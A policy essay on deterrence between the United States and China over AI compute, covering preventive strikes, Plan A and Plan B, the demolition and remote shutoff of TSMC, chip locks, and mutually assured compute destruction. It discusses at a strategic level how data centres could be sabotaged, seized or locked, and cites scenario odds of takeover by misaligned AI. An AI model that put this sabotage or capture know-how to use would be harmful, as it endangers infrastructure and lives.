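In the model, the best time to strike is well before superintelligence. The attacker then has fewer targets, and losing a factory deprives the rival of more of the chips it will need. But this is also when governments have the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous. By the time AI systems are visibly doing their own research, most of the necessary chips are already running.

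A government that took MAIM seriously would therefore feel pressure to attack based on a forecast. This is the preventive motive that Fearon described, except that here nobody can say how fast the balance of power will shift. If the forecast is wrong, the attacker has started a conflict with a nuclear power over a project that might never have become a threat. The model's author doubts that any government would take so drastic a step early, when it would achieve the most. If so, leaders are more likely to attack late, when they are more frightened and an attack would achieve less.

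A weak strike could leave the attacker worse off than no strike. The author gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI. If the blockade frightened Washington into merging its companies' compute, the leading American laboratory might end up with more chips than it would have had otherwise. An attacker that understood this would want its first strike to be as large as possible, which defeats much of the purpose of a gradual escalation ladder.

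The time gained would also be hard to use well. A state that had just lost its data centres would probably move its AI projects into fortified sites under military control and look for AI capabilities that could defeat its attacker. An attacker that wanted the time for safety research would find its rival less willing to cooperate on it. The attack would also give the rival a stronger reason to dominate the attacker, even if the attacker had acted to prevent that.

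The model does not cover seizing chips, but a state that concluded destruction would cause only a short delay might instead seize smaller stocks, such as those in third countries or held by its own companies.

None of this rules out deterrence by milder means. The model's author thinks the threat of cyberattacks or economic collapse might be enough to keep states from automating AI research, but says nobody knows how well such threats would work.

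### Unequal options

The United States would find a campaign of strikes on Chinese compute extremely difficult. According to the model's author, strikes on American compute would be almost impossible for China, because it would have to destroy far more targets, most of them across an ocean. Attacking the chip factories in Taiwan instead would also hurt China, which still relies on Nvidia chips made there, bought legally or smuggled.

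American retaliation would probably make China's position worse. Suppose China destroyed 10 percent of American compute and the United States responded by destroying 90 percent of China's. Based on their 2025 shares of compute, 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, the American lead would grow from about 5 to 1 to about 48 to 1. China's threat therefore has to rely mainly on hacking and covert sabotage, which may work only once or twice before American companies isolate their most important clusters from outside networks. China could also restrict exports of rare earths, but the author thinks the United States could replace these more easily than China could replace advanced chips.

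MAIM is thus much less mutual than its name suggests. The United States can threaten China's programme at several levels of escalation, while China has few good options between a cyberattack and a major war. China therefore has a reason to use its covert access before losing it. This lack of options also gives American leaders reason to doubt Chinese threats, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

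States with nuclear weapons but weak AI industries may be harder to deter than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. Russia has few AI chips to lose, so a threat to sabotage its projects would do little to deter it.

### Plan B

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, but it also describes a Plan B, in which the United States acts alone to slow China down. As Hamamoto (2026) summarises it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the president announces an American-led coalition whose members will share in frontier AI, and treats countries that stay out as adversaries. The government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the main American laboratories into one project under the president's ultimate control, and refuses to admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks give way to physical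 sabotage, and by 2031 advisers are pressing the president either to hand control to AI systems that nobody fully trusts or to move closer to war.

The purpose is to gain time for safety work. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes an earlier version in which the US government secures one to three years of lead time for this work. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an essay for the same group, sets a target of at least a year's lead, which the United States would spend on research into making AI safe. Under MAIM, by contrast, each country would hold back because of the other's threat.

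Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2040, compared the plans assuming that the United States began each one in early 2029. The table gives his middle estimates, as reported by Hamamoto. The slowdown is the time between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that could seize power.

| Plan | Length of the slowdown | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
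| Verified deal (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| Sabotage of China (Plan B) | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks | 50% | 25% |
| American regulation without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| Race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is sure that Plan A is much better than the alternatives. On these numbers, sabotage has only a small advantage over domestic regulation and carries a far greater risk of war. Five of the authors put the chance that Plan B happens at 8 to 15 percent. They consider even a well-run version significantly worse than a deal, and fear that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

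Marsh also suggests that such a contest might end with the United States gaining a decisive strategic advantage and imposing its will on China, or handing control to AI systems that might not be safe. China might see either outcome coming and escalate first. The two might still make a deal, but after years of a hostile buildup there would be many more chips to find and less trust in either side's declarations.

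American preparations for Plan B could in theory make a deal easier to reach. If the United States were better able to sabotage Chinese data centres, China would do worse without a deal and might accept terms sooner. Marsh is wary of such preparations because they also make racing more attractive to the United States and more alarming to China. Merging American laboratories and shutting out inspectors would especially alarm China, which could take these steps for the start of a final push.

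Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, now thinks the United States should begin with rules for its own companies and then invite China to match them. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. If he is right, the United States could gain some of the time that Plan B is meant to provide without attacking anything, and China would have less reason to strike first.

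## Disabling one's own chips before a rival can take them

A state can also make its own chips less worth seizing by arranging for them to stop working if they are taken. In the earlier game of waiting and moving, each state would then need to be about 67 percent sure that its rival will hold back for waiting to be the better choice, down from about 86 percent. The threshold falls no further because the owner still loses its chips, and a rival that only wants to deprive the owner of them has as much reason to attack as before.

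If an owner can disable its own chips, a rival might trick it into destroying them by faking an attack. Suppose the chips are worth 100 to their owner, and a captor's use of them would do the owner another 100 in harm. Destroying the chips loses 100 whether or not the attack is real. Waiting loses 200 if the attack is real and nothing if it is fake, so the owner should destroy the chips only if it thinks the chance of a real attack is above 50 percent. If the owner can instead lock the chips so that a captor can't use them, and a false alarm loses only 1 in work before they are unlocked, it should lock them once that chance exceeds about 1 percent. The owner can therefore use a reversible lock on weak evidence, but if it waits for enough evidence to justify destroying the chips, it may be too late to do so.

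### Demolition

Physical destruction is the hardest measure for a captor to undo, but the owner may wait months or years for replacements. It is also slow without preparation. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 1,400 racks. If a crew needed two minutes to ruin each rack, ten crews would need nearly five hours, and a raiding force might arrive sooner. Explosives installed in advance would work faster but would endanger the staff every day, because a hacker, an electrical fault or a frightened guard could set them off. A host government might also forbid a foreign company to keep explosives in its data centre.

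### The "Broken Nest" proposal for Taiwan

The best-known demolition plan concerns Taiwan's chip factories. In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that victory would bring China an economic crisis instead of a technological gain.

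McKinney and Harris knew that Beijing might not believe Taiwan's threat to destroy TSMC, the country's most important company, so they suggested an automatic mechanism that would be triggered once an invasion was confirmed. There might be little time for debate, since a Chinese analyst told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. They also proposed that the United States plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers. Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines to deter a German invasion in the Second World War. But Sweden was already selling Germany the ore, so Germany had little need to invade for it.

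In the article, the Taiwanese destroy their own plants, but some Americans have talked of doing it for them. According to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023), Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Congressman Seth Moulton also raised the idea of blowing up TSMC, though Liberty Times noted that he offered it as an example, not necessarily as the best strategy. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, had earlier called disabling or destroying the company "table stakes". He did not want to leave this to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

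Taiwanese officials objected strongly to destroying the island's chip plants. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defence minister, said in 2023 that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing Taiwan's facilities, Taiwan News reported. Hioe (2023) notes that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, thought destruction unnecessary because the plants cannot produce chips without foreign machines and parts, and in Taiwan News he compared a captured TSMC to a golden hen that could no longer lay. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan would need chips for its own missiles during the war. That need would matter most in a long war, since an advanced chip takes about three months to make.

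Critics also doubted that the threat would deter China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed, and that such talk helps Beijing portray the United States as an untrustworthy partner. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the proposal, Cliff (2022) agrees with Eric Chan of the US Air Force that losing the chip industry would be minor compared with the other costs of war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy.

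McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that the plants are still part of China's calculation, even if they are not its main motive. He cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. The critics are probably right that ruined plants would not stop an invasion launched for political reasons, but disabling the plants would prevent China from adding to its AI compute. A reliable plan to do so would also give the United States less reason to bomb them.

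In a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason concluded that a threat by Taiwan to destroy its chip factories has limited credibility. Taiwan would be destroying its main industry while it might still hope to win or negotiate.

### Switching off the factory machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. According to the report, carried by TechCentral, each machine needs regular updates, and ASML can use the same access to force a shutdown. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. However, TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already said publicly that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable".

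McKinney prefers this method to demolition. It could stop all the machines almost at once and is less likely to be triggered by accident, and the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more believable. The world would lose most of its supply of advanced chips while the machines were off, but ASML could presumably restart any that survived the war.

The shutoff command might never reach the machines. McKinney notes that Taiwan depends on fifteen fibre-optic cables for its internet, and China could cut them and jam satellite links before landing troops. The machines would then run until they broke down for lack of ASML's spare parts, which Bloomberg's sources expected to happen quickly. McKinney doubts that a lack of parts would keep the machines out of use permanently, because Chinese engineers have done better than expected with older lithography machines. The reported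 shutoff covers only EUV machines, so plants with older equipment could keep making simpler chips. A hacker who gained control of the shutoff could also halt much of the world's AI chip production without an invasion.

Nobody has publicly settled these questions since. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers makes an invasion of Taiwan self-defeating, and that a self-sufficient TSMC would invite one. This protection would weaken if China learned to maintain EUV machines itself. American officials claimed in 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China, but DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that they had published no evidence.

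Some people close to Beijing appear to want the factories intact. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026) reports that in August a Beijing-linked social media account proposed that TSMC keep its managerial independence after unification and gain access to the mainland market. It also reports that O'Brien has since clarified three times that only China would destroy TSMC.

### Chips that stop without authorisation

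A chip with a built-in lock, unlike today's AI chips, would run only while it kept receiving "continue" messages, encrypted authorisations from whoever controls the lock. In a simple design, the owner keeps a secret key and each chip stores a matching public key. The owner signs a message with the secret key, naming one chip and allowing it a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops at zero unless a new message has arrived. A technician can deliver the message by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

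The size of the allowance determines how much a captor can do. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example need about 29 days for their training run. A captor can complete about 3 percent of that run before the chips stop if each message allows one day's work, and all of it if each message allows a month's work. But with a one-day allowance, any fault that blocks the messages for longer than a day will stop every chip the owner has. An enemy could cause such a fault by cutting cables or attacking the computers that sign the messages.

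The damage is easy to undo, because the chips start again when the messages resume. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they would lose some hours of work and the time the chips were idle. But a captor could also restart the chips by stealing the secret key or forcing the owner's staff to sign new messages. A captor with good laboratories might also alter the chips to bypass the lock, though a long delay would make them much less useful in a race.

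*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes locks of this kind and automatic shutdown of clusters above a size limit, but acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready. Owners could not easily add a secure lock to the millions of chips already in use. Software locks would be ready sooner, but an expert with physical control of the machines could probably remove the locks.

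### Erasing keys and model weights

An owner can keep a model's weights encrypted in storage and erase the key if intruders arrive. Erasing the key takes less than a second, however large the model is, because the key is tiny. After a false alarm, an owner with another copy of the key elsewhere only has to wait for the model to reload, but an owner that erased its only copy has lost the model.

Erasing the key that decrypts a model's weights won't protect them if the captor has already copied the key or the weights, perhaps by hacking. Unless the chips have special protection, the weights must also be readable inside them while the model runs, so intruders who reached a running machine might extract them. The chips would still work after the erasure, and a state with its own models could use them. Designers could prevent this by making each chip depend on an internal key that the owner can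 permanently erase. Erasing that key would disable the chip for good, but a software error could do the same to thousands of chips at once.

TSMC protects its designs at its plant in Nanjing, China, without relying on anyone to act in an emergency. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) describes how the company keeps its most sensitive data in Taiwan and sends it over an encrypted line only when the plant needs it, in a form that can be used only once. Anyone who seized the plant would get little of that data. AI developers could similarly keep their most valuable weights out of data centres in exposed countries, though they would then have to serve customers there from farther away.

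### The French fleet

Even if these measures work, a third party may not trust the owner to use them. Kumar reports that policy circles now discuss Operation Catapult, Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet, as a model for dealing with TSMC. France's navy was still largely intact after the armistice with Germany in June 1940. Its commander, Admiral François Darlan, promised the British that Germany would never get the ships and ordered crews to scuttle them if foreigners tried to take them. But the armistice required most ships to return to their home ports for disarmament under German or Italian supervision. Germany already held some of those ports, and crews there might not have had time to scuttle their ships.

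On 3 July a British force gave the French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, six hours to choose between joining the British, sailing to a British port or the West Indies, and scuttling its ships. When talks failed, the British opened fire, killing nearly 1,300 sailors, sinking one battleship and crippling others. Another battleship escaped to Toulon. The French government broke off diplomatic relations with Britain.

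At Alexandria, in Egypt, the same dispute ended peacefully. The French admiral agreed to unload his ships' fuel and remove essential parts of their guns, and the British could see that he had done so. The ships stayed there, intact but unable to fight, until they joined the Allies in 1943.

German troops entered the naval base at Toulon before dawn on 27 November 1942. The French crews had prepared to scuttle their ships, and the Germans lost time finding their way through the dockyard. The French scuttled about 75 vessels, including three battleships, and left only a few smaller ships usable. This kept Darlan's promise, which the British had refused to rely on nearly two and a half years earlier.

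Toulon does not prove that the attack at Mers-el-Kébir was unnecessary. The crews at Toulon were on board and had been on alert since German forces moved into southern France about two weeks earlier. Ships laid up in a German-held port in 1940 would have been much easier to capture. Britain had some reason to doubt that the French could keep their promise, even if it believed they meant it.

### Locks on American nuclear weapons

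The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons on allied soil. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered the military in 1962 to install permissive action links on its nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because of the risk that allied troops or others could take them. These locks prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code, which senior commanders keep elsewhere. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

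A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon locked until somebody with authority unlocks it. Unlike the scuttling order, it does not depend on the guards acting in time, and a false alarm destroys nothing. A thief would still have the nuclear material and a chance to study the design, just as someone who seized a locked AI chip could still take the hardware apart.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the owner uses the locks properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied. The US government has publicised the existence of its nuclear locks but keeps the details secret, so other governments have to take much of the system on trust.

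### What an outside state would need to see

Suppose the United States fears that China will capture a cluster in a third country. It could destroy the cluster in advance, as Britain tried to do with the French ships, or leave the owner to disable it. The higher the stakes, the more reliable the owner's plan must be. Suppose American officials see a 50 percent chance of an attempted capture, and estimate the harm to the United States at 100 units if the capture succeeds and 5 if they strike first. They should then hold back only if the plan has less than a 10 percent chance of failing. If they think the captured chips could decide who dominates the world, and put the harm from capture at 1,000, they should tolerate no more than a 1 percent chance of failure. China could reason the same way about chips that American troops might seize.

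A promise alone would rarely give them this much confidence. They would want to count the chips, choose some at random, and watch those chips stop working when their authorisation expired. They would also need evidence that the lock would work even if communications failed and the staff were dead or under duress. The captor would have to be unable to obtain the secret keys, and the longest authorisation would have to be too short for a dangerous training run. If the plan were to demolish the chips, they would want to see the charges in place and know how long the guards could hold out.

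If an attack came, the outside state would need proof within hours that the chips had stopped. Otherwise it might bomb the site even though the lock had worked. Sensors that reported each chip's status could help, but a captor might cut their connection or send false readings. The owner may also resist detailed inspections, because inspectors might learn how to defeat the lock.

Even complete proof of this kind reassures a state only if it is worried about someone other than the owner using the chips. An American company could show China that its Gulf chips would be useless to an invader, but the US government could still order the company to authorise them for a military project. China could do the same with its own companies, so neither government has much reason to trust a lock that the other controls.

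## How mutually assured compute destruction is meant to work

Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is an agreed arrangement in which each side can quickly destroy or disable the other's chips. A government might accept it even if it doesn't trust its rival to keep its own chips locked. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would be enforced this way. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal failed, both sides should lose the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would start from roughly the old position. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the group's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

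### From declarations to destruction

In the scenario, the two governments start in 2029 by identifying who owns AI chips. Hamamoto reports that companies must declare their chips if they have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year the rule covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. All new training stops in the meantime. Existing models keep running, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new one.

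Both countries then move their chips into what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Auditors in the chip factories check that new chips go there too. Each government therefore knows where its rival's chips are, but the rival could still expel the auditors and use the chips.

Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), the United States and China would build their new data centres in third countries that the rival's forces can easily reach. American chips would go to Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia, and Chinese chips would go to Canada. The American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted authorisations called continue messages, and the Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If China detected a violation, it would stop the messages and destroy the American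 data centres, and the United States could do the same in Canada.

The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Withholding messages is quick and reversible, but it fails if the owner has secretly disabled the lock. A missile works on any chip, but the damage can't be undone. Putting the chips in third countries lets a government carry out the threat without attacking its rival's homeland, and ideally without killing anyone. But if staff need an hour's warning to leave, the owner will also learn of the attack an hour ahead.

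In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. The declaration threshold implies a total of about 280 million in 2029, so chips from before the deal make up less than half a percent of the 2034 stock. Each country also keeps some chips in cold storage, switched off under the agreement and out of reach of the destruction arrangement. Forethought gives the United States 80 percent of these and China 8 percent. The two countries therefore risk very different losses, because if both sides destroyed everything else, the United States would go from having less than twice China's compute to having ten times as much.

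The host countries also differ. Canada is a military ally of the United States and would probably help it against the Chinese sites, while Mongolia has no such alliance with China and its constitution bars foreign troops unless parliament passes a law to admit them. Friedman complains that Plan A treats both countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Either could refuse to become a target, charge heavily for the risk, or seize the chips.

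### Why factories and robots must be exposed too

Destroying data centres would achieve little if the violator could soon replace them. At the scenario's fivefold yearly growth in the early 2030s, a country that lost every chip but kept its factories running on schedule would replace them all in about five months. At the slower growth of the later 2030s, this would take about 18 months. Robots that could build more factories would shorten these times, so Forethought concludes that MACD must cover the robots as well.

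Plan A therefore confines chip factories and robots to special economic zones, which all parties monitor and the rival can easily destroy. In peacetime, monitoring the zones also lets the American and Chinese governments hold each other to similar economic growth. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American one would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years, enough to crush its rival without breaking any rule on AI training.

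But the more the zones contain, the more each side stands to lose. According to Hamamoto, AI and robots do about 20 percent of all work (by value) in 2032 and about 85 percent in 2035. By then, carrying out MACD would destroy most of the physical economy. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that a country whose economy depended less on chips might start the destruction on purpose, because it would come out ahead.

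Zones on a country's own soil would also lose the main benefit of building in Mongolia and Canada, because a Chinese missile strike on a robot factory in Texas would be an attack on the United States even if the treaty permitted it. Demolition charges already on the site would remove the need for a missile, but American workers would have to live beside explosives that China could set off.

### Capturing a site instead of destroying it

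A country that can easily destroy a data centre can often also send soldiers to seize it. Chinese troops who took the Mongolian sites would find power, cooling, networks and spare parts in place, which most captors lack. In the basic design, China also issues the continue messages that authorise the chips to run, so the lock would stop any captor except China.

The table shows what each side would have left if the United States held 35 percent of the world's compute and China held 20 percent when the crisis began. It leaves out cold storage and assumes that captured chips work.

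| What each side does to the other's chips | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Both destroy | 0 | 0 |
| China captures, United States destroys | 0 | 35 |
| United States captures, China destroys | 20 | 0 |
| Both capture | 20 | 35 |

Each side ends up with more compute by capturing its rival's chips than by destroying them, whatever the rival does. If both sides succeed in capturing chips, they swap stocks and China takes the lead. MACD relies on both governments expecting the result in the first row, but if capture is feasible, each has a reason to aim for a different result.

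Plan A anticipates attempts to capture the data centres. In Hamamoto's account, if the deal collapses, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to keep the United States from taking them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, also sees the placement of the data centres as a way to stop a defector from gaining a decisive advantage in compute. The AI Futures Project called for "self-destruct switches on datacenters" in a one-page summary published in September.

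In this version the owner destroys its own chips to keep them from a captor, whereas Forethought describes the rival destroying them to punish a violation. The two can work together, but the owner must act before the intruders take control, as the French crews did at Toulon. Its leaders must also destroy nearly all their country's compute on a warning that may be false. They should act on weaker evidence when a captor could do more harm with the chips. In the earlier example, the owner needed to see more than a 50 percent chance of a real attack, but if a captor could do ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent.

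### Making captured chips useless

The simplest fix is to require authorisation from both sides. Each chip would store two public keys and run only if it had valid messages from both its owner and the rival. China could still stop American chips by withholding its message, but Chinese soldiers in Mongolia could not run them without a message from the United States. The owner loses little control, since it can switch off its own chips anyway. However, the scheme adds a second set of computers whose failure could stop all the chips.

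The length of each authorisation is harder to settle. The AI Futures Project's scaling rule implies that an intelligence explosion would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. In 2033, a captor with a day's authorisation left could complete about 7 percent of the explosion. Limiting a captor to the same share in 2040 would require authorisations that last only an hour, and a fault in the system that lasted longer than that would stop much of the world's economy.

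A captor might eventually bypass the two-signature lock on the chips. The delay would also hurt the captor less than in an ordinary race. Under MACD the victim has lost almost everything except its cold storage, so the captor could spend months working on the lock.

Chips that disable themselves when someone breaks in would close this gap. Sensors in the building and racks could lock the chips at the first sign of intrusion, and the chips could permanently erase their internal keys if the owner did not cancel the alarm within, say, three days. The owner would then lose only some work to a false alarm, but a captor would have three days to defeat the lock. The sensors would have to react to the owner's soldiers as well as the rival's, or a violator could take full control of its own site. The sensors would also let terrorists and hackers shut down a superpower's compute with a small raid.

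Limits on nearby troops would give these measures time to work. Forethought suggests that the United States should have no military presence near its data centres or their host country, and that the same should apply to others. That rule would stop an owner from defending its chips after a violation. To prevent capture, the rule would have to bind the rival too, and geography makes this difficult. If China pulled its troops 500 kilometres back from a site, a road convoy travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would take about ten hours to reach it, but helicopters would take only about two.

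Negotiators could instead put the chips far from both armies and rely on switches or charges inside the buildings. That would make capture much harder. But if the owner had tampered with those devices, the rival would have no quick alternative, which is why the plan puts the sites within the rival's reach. I expect that two-party authorisation and intrusion locks would stop capture from being the better choice, but only if both governments trusted hardware that nobody has yet built at this scale.

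### A violator that defends its own sites

Forethought describes how a government might cheat and prepare for being discovered. The government would undermine the monitoring, start a secret intelligence explosion, and keep copying the new model weights and research results to somewhere safe. It would also prepare to hold its data centres for as long as possible, perhaps by disrupting the other side's forces and dropping in troops, and to destroy the other side's data centres as soon as the secret came out.

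How long the troops must hold depends on how fast the explosion is. In 2033, an American force in Mongolia would have to protect the sites from Chinese missiles for up to 15 days, which looks hopeless next door to China and with every supply route crossing Chinese or Russian airspace. In 2040, it might have to hold out for 14 hours, or only four if China took ten hours to notice. Under Gan's weaker scaling rule, the explosion would still take about four days in 2040, making the defence very hard even then. MACD is therefore most convincing in its early years and becomes less so as the stock of chips grows.

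The owner may find it easier to copy the results out than to defend the site. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's data centres have such slow outside connections that sending a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives. These precautions are meant to contain the AI and would not stop the owner's soldiers from carrying the drives out.

Striking the other side's chips could leave the violator with 35 units of compute, or 20 if the violator were China, and the victim with none. The victim could still retaliate with missiles, but if its armed forces had come to rely on AI running in the destroyed data centres, the attack might delay its response by a few crucial hours. Each side would therefore need a way to destroy the other's chips without relying on its own, such as conventional missiles on submarines. This would be the equivalent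 of a secure second-strike capability, aimed at the rival's data centres instead of its cities.

### A crisis hour by hour

Suppose that in 2040 the monitoring devices at a large American site in Mongolia stop transmitting, although the United States has done nothing wrong. Both sides have just received a continue message, which lasts six hours.

| Hour | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses its view of the site and cannot tell a fault from a violation | Hears from engineers that a power fault will take eight hours to repair |
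| 1 | Demands immediate access and puts airborne troops on alert | Agrees to an inspection, but sees the troops and fears a seizure |
| 2 | Sees aircraft heading for the site, with engineers or soldiers aboard | Has sent engineers and a security team |
| 3 | Announces that it will not renew the American authorisations | Says it will not renew the Chinese ones |
| 6 | Sees its chips in Canada stop | Sees its chips in Mongolia stop |

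If both governments wait, inspectors can confirm the fault and the chips can start again. But if the American chips need authorisation only from China, Washington knows that Chinese troops could restart them for their own use. It therefore has a reason to destroy the chips at about hour 5, before the troops arrive. Beijing would see explosions at the site and might think the United States was hiding evidence. If the chips needed authorisation from both sides, Washington could wait longer.

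If the United States is cheating, and began a 14-hour intelligence explosion ten hours before the monitors failed, the explosion finishes at hour 4, two hours before the chips stop. Beijing would have to destroy the sites before hour 4 to prevent this, with the same evidence it would have if the fault were innocent. In 2033, with an explosion that took 15 days, Beijing could spend a day on an inspection and give the cheater only about 7 percent more progress. Washington would face the same choice if the monitors failed at a Chinese site in Canada, except that its troops would be closer and the host country friendlier.

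*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before it reaches this point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic asks whether the plan is to hold a Cuban missile crisis at regular intervals. The AI Futures Project replied that it would gladly adopt a better structure, and that research transparency and MACD would improve on the present situation even without one.

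If monitors failed, a useful first step would be an agreed halt, in which both sides suspend all authorisations at once while a joint team visits the site. Neither would have to accuse the other. Messages would need to be short enough for the halt to take effect quickly. But because AI would be doing most of the work in both economies, leaders would be reluctant to order a halt for every broken sensor, and a cheater could use a run of small faults to wear down their patience.

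### Europe and other powers

Two powers can each put their chips within the other's reach, but there is no obvious place for a third power's chips. Forethought considers a case in which Europe has caught up with the leaders and puts some of its data centres near the United States and some near China. Suppose Europe has 15 percent of the world's compute, split evenly between the two locations. If Europe cheated, the United States could destroy only the half near it, 7.5 percent of the world's compute, and would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. China might hesitate, demand something in return, or capture the chips for itself.

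China and Europe could also cheat together. The United States could then destroy China's 20 points in Canada and the 7.5 European points within its reach. China could destroy all 35 American points in Mongolia. Not counting cold storage, China and Europe would have 7.5 points left between them, and the United States would have none.

Astral Codex Ten expects other countries to join the regime as observers with little say, since none can do much with AI on its own. That may be true at the start, but Plan A is designed to let companies in many countries catch up. Hamamoto reports that the 45 percent of compute outside the United States and China would go mainly to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories, and lists nine examples, including India, Russia, France and Israel.

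One answer is to let every power stop every other power's chips. No pair of cheaters could then protect each other, but mistakes would become more likely. If each rival had a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly shutting down a country's chips, a country with ten rivals would face a yearly risk of about 18 percent. The eleven powers would also need 110 separate arrangements for destroying one another's chips, compared with two in the original design.

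Requiring several powers to agree before a shutdown would reduce mistakes. But a cheater could then avoid a shutdown by winning over enough of the others, and reaching agreement might take too long during a fast intelligence explosion. A country choosing where to put its data centres would also have to guess which neighbours would still be neutral ten years later.

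## Whether a state would carry out the destruction

Suppose the United States starts a forbidden intelligence explosion in its Mongolian data centres and China finds out in time. Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), China could destroy those data centres, but the United States would then destroy China's in Canada. China can either give up its own chips to destroy its rival's, or keep them and join the race. In the Forethought essay on Plan A, Tom Davidson worries more about this decision than about any technical weakness in the plan.

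Davidson finds nuclear deterrence a discouraging precedent. The United States does not attack Russia with nuclear weapons because it fears retaliation, and peace holds as long as both sides do nothing. Under MACD, a violator wins if the other side does nothing. If the United States cheated, China might spare the American data centres for fear of losing its own, and that fear would protect the violator. A country deciding whether to answer a nuclear attack has also already suffered much of the damage, whereas China's economy would still be intact when it had to choose.

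### What the victim would have to believe

Let L be what the victim loses if both sides destroy each other's chips, and D the harm it suffers if the violator's explosion succeeds. Let p be the probability that the violation is real and will succeed if nobody stops it, and r the probability that destroying the chips does stop it. The victim should act only if

p > L / (rD)

The table shows how high p must be if destruction would deprive the victim of all the work that AI and robots do in the scenario, which is about 20 percent of the total in 2032 and 85 percent in 2035. The value of the victim's economy is set at 100.

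| Harm if the violator succeeds | 2032, destruction sure to work | 2032, even chance of working | 2035, destruction sure to work | 2035, even chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (as bad as losing the whole economy) | 20% | 40% | 85% | Never worth it |
| 500 (five times as bad) | 4% | 8% | 17% | 34% |

The real losses could be smaller if people went back to their old jobs, or larger if food and power supplies failed. But the victim becomes more reluctant to destroy the chips as its economy depends more on them.

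The lower row describes leaders who are very afraid of a rival's superintelligence, but Davidson doubts their fear will last. A new president may care less about the danger, or public support for the pause may fade. The economic loss would be certain and immediate, and companies would fight to prevent it. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington over export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy to be orders of magnitude greater.

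The violator can also reduce r by copying out its new model weights and algorithms, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild. Even a government that would eventually act might deliberate for a few days first, and a fast explosion could be over by then.

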